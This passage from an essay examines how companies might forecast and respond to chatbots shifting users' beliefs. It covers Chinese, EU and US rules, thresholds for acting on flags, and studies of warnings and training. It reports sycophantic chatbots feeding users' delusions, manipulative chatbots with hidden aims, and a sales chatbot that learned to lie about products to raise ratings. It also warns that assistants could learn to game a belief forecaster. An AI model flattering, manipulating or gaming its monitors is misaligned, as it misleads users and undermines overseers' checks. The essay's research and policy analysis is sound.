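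The new rule on flattery is closer to effect-based monitoring, because catering to a user breaks it only if certain effects follow. The rule on manipulation also depends on the decision the user makes and the harm that results. Neither rule specifies how a provider should detect these outcomes. Large providers must submit safety assessments covering, for example, how long people use the service and how it handles users in extreme states. The listed topics don't include how the service changes users' beliefs, although the list is open-ended.

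Many ordinary assistants may fall outside the measures, which don't apply to question answering, work assistants, education or research unless the service involves continuing emotional interaction. The engineer's first question about light would be exempt, though two hundred messages of praise might be covered.

The boundary may depend on technical standards. Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps to write such standards in China. He would treat a conversation as emotional interaction if it met at least two of three conditions:

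- The AI is actively recognising the user's emotions.
- The results affect its replies.
- It has a structured, empathetic style.

If a company monitored users' emotions and used the results to make replies safer, it would meet the first two conditions, so the safeguard itself could bring an ordinary assistant under the rules. A forecast of factual beliefs might avoid this, as long as it didn't rely on recognising emotions. Hong made his proposal while the measures were still a draft. In late July, an official at the China Electronics Standardization Institute was still calling for work on supporting standards, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

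Zhong (2026) reported in the overseas edition of *People's Daily* that companion apps such as EVE and MoMood had begun to require adults to give their name, identity number and an emergency contact's phone number. Some platforms had blocked minors from logging in between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Yao Rong, an education professor quoted in the article, said pop-ups and a mode for minors don't prove that a platform has done its duty. He would also check whether its design encourages dependence and whether it acts effectively when it finds a risk.

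The fines are small for a large company. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives a maximum of 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation has harmed someone's life or health and other laws set no penalty. Authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service. The law firm thinks the measures probably don't apply to providers outside China.

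### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The main ban has four parts, and a system must meet all of them:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
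3. This causes someone to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The first part concerns the method, and the rest concern its effect. The third part requires a judgement about what the person would have done without the manipulation, so it serves as a legal form of comparison baseline.

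Causing a false belief is not enough to break this ban. An engineer who only believes that he has refuted relativity has not made a harmful decision, but if he mortgages his house to publish the theory, his case may meet the third and fourth parts. The first part would still be difficult to meet, because his assistant had no plan to deceive him. Under the Act's recitals, a provider need not have intended the harm, but a lawyer could still argue that habitual flattery is not a "purposefully" manipulative technique.

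The ban gives companies a reason to measure their influence but doesn't require them to. It would also be hard to enforce from transcripts alone, because transcripts don't show whether the engineer would have mortgaged the house anyway.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, deals with beliefs more directly. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess. The description of that risk covers distorted beliefs as well as behaviour, and mentions conversations that influence people over several turns in ways they can't reasonably detect.

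However, the code covers strategic manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. A developer could address that risk by testing a model on volunteers before release, as Akbulut and colleagues did with Gemini. The engineer's case fits the code awkwardly because he is one man and nobody is manipulating him strategically. Flattery that misled a million people, each in a different way, would also fit awkwardly.

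Other European duties have less to do with users' beliefs. The Digital Services Act will soon require OpenAI to assess some of ChatGPT's risks to society, though perhaps not those of ordinary chat. Since 2 August 2026, providers of companions and chatbots have also had to tell users that the system is not human (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*), but the engineer always knew this.

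### American letters, lawsuits and companion laws

In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to publish timelines for detecting and responding to such outputs, and to notify users exposed to potentially harmful ones.

The attorneys general are asking for content-based monitoring, because "outputs" refers to what the chatbot writes. A user could receive a notice without having believed any of it. The request goes further than current practice in one respect, because a company would have to tell users that its assistant had misbehaved even if they showed no sign of distress. OpenAI's sycophancy classifiers flagged most of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks when Adler ran them afterwards. If OpenAI had run them during the conversation and followed the attorneys general's request, Brooks could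 have received a warning long before he worked out the truth.

The letter is not a law, but states followed it with lawsuits in 2026. Private lawsuits had already begun. The mother of a Florida teenager who killed himself sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that a chatbot had subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The parties settled. Another suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the delusions of a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself. In early 2026, a court combined several mental health cases against OpenAI into one proceeding in California.

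These cases depend partly on whether the chatbot changed the person or merely talked to someone who was already ill. A belief monitor would try to answer the same question. OpenAI says the facts are complex and that the initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

California and New York have also passed laws on companion chatbots. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human and to point users who may harm themselves towards crisis support. People can sue a company that breaks it. Singer and Sheehan note that it is somewhat unclear whether either state's law covers general-purpose chatbots that people use for companionship.

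California's duties resemble China's, but China specifies more of the safeguards and has officials check them, while California gives companies more freedom and relies on the threat of lawsuits. California's approach leaves more room for belief monitoring, since a company could choose it as one of its safeguards. Neither approach requires companies to look for users who are calm and safe but whose beliefs are becoming less accurate.

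### Does any rule require, permit or forbid effect-based monitoring?

None of these rules requires a company to predict how a conversation will change a user's beliefs. China's bans on induced dependence and manipulation come closest, because a provider can't be sure it is complying if it never measures those effects. But the harms in question are dependence, damaged relationships and bad decisions, which a provider could monitor without estimating anyone's beliefs.

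None of these laws bans such forecasts outright either. The main restrictions come from data protection law, especially the GDPR's limits on inferring people's health or their religious or political beliefs. In China, a company would need separate consent to train a forecaster on sensitive personal information from users' conversations. The EU's AI Act also bans most systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, but that ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a person's voice, so it would not apply to a forecaster that only reads text.

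A company may therefore run an effect-based monitor if it respects these limits, but fear of lawsuits could discourage it. Suppose a monitor forecasts at message forty that the engineer's belief will rise from 15 to 80, and the company does nothing. If he later loses his house, his lawyer could use the forecast to argue that the company knew. A company without a monitor would have no such record, although a court might still decide that it should have looked. Unless regulators ask for measurements or protect companies that make them in good faith, a cautious legal department might prefer not to have the forecast.

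## What should happen after a conversation is flagged?

The right response depends on how often flags are wrong and how much a wrong flag would harm the user. A mistaken flag does the user no harm if the company only adds the conversation to a count of flagged conversations, but it could damage his marriage if the company tells his wife that he seems to be losing touch with reality.

### How precise do the flags need to be?

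Doctors can decide when a test result justifies acting by comparing the harm of a missed disease with the harm of an unnecessary procedure. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer was at least 20 percent. That threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* uses the same rule to calculate the threshold from the harms. If a miss is four times as bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ (4 + 1), or 20 percent.

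For a monitor, let *B* be what the user gains when the company responds to a correct flag, and *C* what the user loses when it responds to a mistaken one. Responding does more good than harm on average if:

precision > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

The ratios in this table are rough judgements about false beliefs, not measurements.

| Response | What a mistaken flag costs the user | *B* : *C* | Precision needed |
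|---|---|---|---|
| Count it in a total | Almost nothing | – | Any, if the error rates are known |
| Alter the next reply | One needlessly sceptical answer | 49 : 1 | 2% |
| Warn the user | Doubt about good advice | 9 : 1 | 10% |
| Change the model | An interrupted conversation, perhaps with a less capable model | 4 : 1 | 20% |
| Send it to a human reviewer | A stranger reads a private conversation | 1 : 1 | 50% |
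| Notify someone else | Someone the user knows hears a false and embarrassing claim | 1 : 9 | 90% |

On these figures, the example monitor could be used to alter replies but not to issue warnings. It raised 761 correct flags and 9,992 false ones, a precision of 7 percent. If a needless change to a reply does 1/49 as much harm as a useful change does good, the false flags cancel the benefit of about 204 correct ones, which leaves a clear net benefit. If a needless warning does 1/9 as much harm as a useful warning does good, the false flags cancel the benefit of about 1,110 correct ones, more than the 761 the monitor raised.

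Low precision can be enough when the harm is grave and the response is gentle. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2024) describes an economic study of American primary care. For predictions of suicide attempts, a safety plan with phone calls was cost-effective at a precision of 0.8 percent, while a course of therapy needed 1.7 percent. Few false beliefs are as dangerous as a suicide attempt, so a monitor for false beliefs would usually need higher precision.

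Precision is an average over all flags, and some flagged conversations are much more worrying than others. Seyedsalehi and Fazel recommend giving each patient a probability instead of sorting patients into high and low risk. These probabilities have to be calibrated, so about 10 percent of the cases given a 10 percent risk should turn out badly. A belief forecast expressed in points would first have to be converted into a probability of harm and checked for calibration.

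The formula also assumes that the response works. Suppose a false belief is 20 times as bad for the user as an unnecessary warning. If warnings prevent half of that harm, *B* is 10 times *C*, and a precision of 9 percent is enough. If they prevent a twentieth of it, *B* equals *C*, and the required precision is 50 percent. If they prevent none of it, the warnings are not justified even when every flag is correct.

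### Altering the next reply

After a conversation is flagged, a company could instruct the assistant to give the strongest objection to the engineer's theory, or to ask him what result would prove it wrong. This would do him little harm if the theory was good. But it might not help much, since Anthropic found that some of its models rarely corrected course in conversations where an older Claude may have been flattering the user.

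The closest test of using forecasts this way involved AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model predict the consequences of an agent's next action. They compared agents without forecasts, agents that could ask for a forecast and ignore it, and agents whose actions a forecast could block. The table gives the agents' scores out of 100 on digital office tasks.

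| Model | Safety, no forecast | Safety, optional forecast | Safety, binding forecast | Task completion, no forecast | Task completion, binding forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

In the office tasks, binding forecasts made all four models safer, but optional ones made two of them slightly less safe. In simulated household tasks, binding forecasts raised the share of tasks Gemini completed safely from 20 to 33 percent but lowered that share for the other three models. Models with binding forecasts also used about six times as many tokens as models without forecasts in the office tasks, and three times as many in the household tasks.

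Some of the improvement did not depend on the content of the forecasts. Replacing Qwen's forecasts with irrelevant text raised its safety score by another 3.5 points but lowered its completion score by 10.5. With the forecasts reversed, it scored 90.1 for safety and only 13.7 for completion, and an agent that gets very little done has few chances to break a rule.

A chat company could test whether its forecasts are useful by comparing two groups of volunteers. It would alter replies in flagged conversations for one group and in the same number of randomly chosen conversations for the other. If both groups ended up with equally accurate beliefs, the forecast would be adding nothing, and the company could instead make its assistant more sceptical in every conversation. The trial should also measure how often the altered replies discourage people from pursuing good ideas, because an assistant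 could prevent many false beliefs just by objecting to everything.

Two other findings probably carry over to chat. Forecasts of risk were generally less reliable several steps ahead, so a monitor's prediction of message two hundred from message forty may be unreliable too. Some agents also treated a low-risk forecast as a reason to skip further checks, so a company shouldn't assume an unflagged conversation is safe. The comparison is limited, though, because Zhao and colleagues could run an action in a sandbox to see what it did, but nobody can test a reply's effect on the engineer without sending it.

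A company never observes how a user would have reacted to a reply it decided not to send. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) describes an assistant that predicts the user's response to a draft and can revise the draft before sending it. To train those predictions, the researchers had a simulated user respond to the discarded drafts. A belief monitor trained this way would inherit the weaknesses of simulated users.

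### Warning the user

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* provides the best evidence that warnings during a conversation can protect people. Its 488 American participants asked a chatbot for advice on an everyday topic and sent it seven to ten messages. The chatbot had a hidden harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, an interface that reveals the manipulation in stages:

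1. After the chatbot's third reply, a compulsory notice says that the chatbot could be manipulative and names the kind of pressure in the latest reply: emotional, cognitive or social. A short tutorial follows.
2. A small tag under each manipulative reply names the kind of pressure it uses.
3. If the user clicks on a reply, the interface highlights the manipulative phrase, explains the tactic and names the hidden aim it may serve.
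4. A summary in the style of a nutrition label shows how many replies used a tactic and what a healthier assistant would have done.

People with the ordinary window moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, while those with DISARM moved 3.3 points, or 78 percent less. The warnings reduced people's trust in the chatbot's good intentions more than their willingness to act on its advice. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 3.5 with DISARM and 5.0 without it, while willingness averaged 3.2 with DISARM and 4.2 without it.

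The researchers sorted the 1,927 messages from DISARM users into 16 kinds of response. In about 40 percent of messages, people carried on without resisting. In 28 percent they argued with the advice, for example by saying that it didn't suit their circumstances. In 24 percent they tried to change how the chatbot answered, as in "could you stop pushing the paid apps". In fewer than 5 percent they challenged its motives. The more often people argued or expressed disbelief, the less they tended to move towards the chatbot's aim, but this may be because people who are hard to persuade argue more.

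DISARM labels tactics but doesn't predict their effects on the user. Its tags also came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which a real monitor wouldn't have. When the researchers tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, a language model's labels hardly agreed with theirs (a kappa of 0.11 at most). Two of the researchers agreed with each other only moderately.

### Warnings work less well against flattery

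The engineer's chatbot had no hidden aim, and warnings seem to help less in cases like his. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their own lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a permanent banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less than people who saw no banner, but they were about as sure that they were in the right and no more willing to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that such labels may give "a false sense of protection".

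Simple warnings have worked better against chatbots set up to persuade. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning roughly halved how far a political chatbot moved their views. In one of the two experiments, the researchers told another group which side the chatbot would argue for, but this made no detectable difference beyond the general warning.

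One explanation for the contrast is that a warning gives people a reason to resist someone who is pushing them, whereas a flatterer tells them what they already want to hear. Another is that the banner was too general, and DISARM worked because it pointed out specific phrases. The general warning about political persuasion worked well, which favours the first explanation, but none of these studies tested DISARM on a chatbot that merely flattered people.

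Until someone does, changing the assistant's replies looks like a better first response for the engineer than showing a banner. Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend changing the model's behaviour, for example by having it ask questions that help users think through their situation before it takes their side.

### What a mistaken warning costs

Every chatbot in the DISARM experiment was manipulative, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when the interface wrongly flags an honest one, though one result gives a hint. DISARM users became less confident that AI assistants in general have their users' best interests in mind. Their average rating had fallen from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 7 by the end of the experiment, when the researchers had revealed the chatbot's aim to everyone, while the other group's had hardly changed.

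*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) provides more relevant evidence, because its chatbot was instructed to persuade people with facts and evidence. It moved 1,500 British adults by an average of 12.6 points on policy questions when they saw no notice. A label saying that the content was AI-generated made no real difference (13.1 points), but a card revealing the chatbot's persuasive aim and instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points. If the chatbot's arguments were sound, the card made people discount good reasons. But the chatbot was also instructed to hide its aim, so people had some reason to be suspicious.

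Warnings about false information have a similar side effect. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, advice on spotting fake news and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the US, Poland and Hong Kong. In the US and Poland, most of these reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) cites research in which maliciously applied labels made authentic content less credible.

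The damage may be limited. Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust in AI overall, and when Hoes and colleagues contacted their American participants a week later, the effects had disappeared. But a novelist whose work triggers a warning every day might learn to ignore warnings, including correct ones. Researchers could measure the damage directly by giving people an honest assistant, showing some of them false DISARM tags, and counting how much good advice they reject.

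### Changing the model or involving other people

Switching to another model, as OpenAI already does for some sensitive conversations, makes sense if the first model can't stop flattering the user. The company should tell the user about the switch, since he might otherwise think the same assistant had changed its mind about his theory. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* suggests that the user's own resistance, such as a request for balance or an order to stop, could trigger a transfer to a model without the hidden aim. It also recommends offering a way out, such as a new conversation or a source other than AI, because an interface that only labels manipulation may reassure people that it is safe to stay.

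Human review of belief forecasts would be very expensive. If there are 100 million conversations a day, 1 in 1,300 is severe, and half of all flags are correct, reviewers would have to read about 154,000 conversations a day to find every severe case. At ten minutes each, that is full-time work for about 3,200 people. A company could afford this only for a small subset, such as forecasts of a dangerous medical mistake.

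Review would not make it safe to tell other people about a flag either. If half the flags are right and reviewers judge each one correctly 85 percent of the time, 85 percent of the flags they confirm will be right, which is still below the 90 percent in the table. A forecast that someone will believe a bad theory of physics is never a good enough reason to call his wife. OpenAI's Trusted Contact is easier to defend because it responds to a danger to life that the user has talked about, and because the user chose the contact in advance.

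### Using forecasts to train the assistant

If a company can forecast that a reply will mislead people, it could train its assistant not to write such replies. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a related idea, hindsight simulation, which shows people a simulated outcome before they rate a conversation. Developers commonly train assistants on ratings that people give straight after a conversation, when they can only guess how things will turn out, so an assistant can raise its ratings by making people too optimistic.

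The main test took place in an invented shop. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot could see which of three models had it. Buying a television without it scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying $800 when a suitable television was available for $600 scored 0.75. During training, another language model played the customer and gave the ratings.

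As training on immediate ratings went on, the simulated customers became more satisfied while their true scores fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that televisions had 8K when they didn't. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use a chatbot trained in one of the two ways:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
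| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This is encouraging, but the outcome was easy to simulate correctly because a television either has 8K or it doesn't. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complicated chains of events would need more detailed simulations. Their method can also tolerate some simulation errors, because those errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot can't gain by influencing them. A belief forecaster has to read the assistant's replies, so its errors do depend on them, and the assistant could gain by influencing those errors.

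An assistant trained on belief forecasts could therefore learn to write replies that get good forecasts without changing what people come to believe. The forecasts tested by Shen and colleagues tracked real shifts in belief only weakly, which leaves plenty of room for this. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports a similar problem in models trained to predict what people would say next. Models rewarded by an AI judge learned to score well with the judge but did not get better at simulating people. Training directly on what people had said did improve them.

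The forecaster's own scores can't reveal this failure, because they would be improving. Suppose training reduces the average forecast of harmful shift from 10 points to 2, and a panel of consenting users rates its beliefs before and after talking to each version. If the measured shift falls only from 10 to 9, most of the predicted improvement isn't real. The company should assign the two versions at random and keep the panel's results out of training, or they could stop being an independent check. It would need to repeat the measurement for each new model, because a forecaster that was accurate for one assistant may be wrong about the next. Training on the forecasts could also make them unreliable as live warnings, since the harmful replies most likely to remain are the ones the forecaster misses.

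### May a user refuse the monitor?

The company already decides how its assistant talks to the engineer, so making the assistant less flattering changes the company's own conduct. He could reasonably object to a company managing his opinions, since adults are free to read bad books and believe them, but this change leaves him free to believe what he likes. Sending his conversation to a stranger or contacting his wife, however, makes a decision about his life for him.

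The more a response intrudes on a user, the stronger his right to refuse it should be. A company could count conversations in private totals and correct its assistant's errors by default. It should let users dismiss warnings and switch off individual forecasts, and it should ask permission before involving other people, except when a life is in danger. A user has a weaker claim to refuse when his mistake would harm someone else. A parent may turn off warnings about his theory of light, but the assistant should still correct him if he gets the dose of his child's medicine wrong.

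DISARM has one compulsory notice, and everything after it is optional. In early interviews with 12 people, most wanted to continue the conversation without repeated interruptions, and they rarely used a panel that kept detailed evidence on the screen. Users could also choose how sensitive the monitor is. Seyedsalehi and Fazel point out that patients and clinicians weigh missed cases and false alarms differently, and that a prediction model should be able to accommodate this. Someone who has had a delusion before might want a warning at a 5 percent risk, while a novelist might want one only at 50 percent.

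The engineer may want to switch the monitor off once he believes his theory, so he could agree beforehand to a one-day delay that would give him time to reconsider. In the EU, a company that relies on his consent probably could not impose that delay because of the GDPR's rule on withdrawing consent.

Users should also be able to see their forecasts. A company that secretly uses a forecast to make its assistant's replies more sceptical is exerting the kind of hidden influence the monitor was meant to prevent. The assistant could instead say openly that it has been agreeing a lot and wants to go through the strongest objections. It is better to show the number, along with its typical error, only to users who ask. Being told "You will probably believe this at 80 out of 100" could make one person stop and think and make another more stubborn, so the company should test the message on volunteers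 first.
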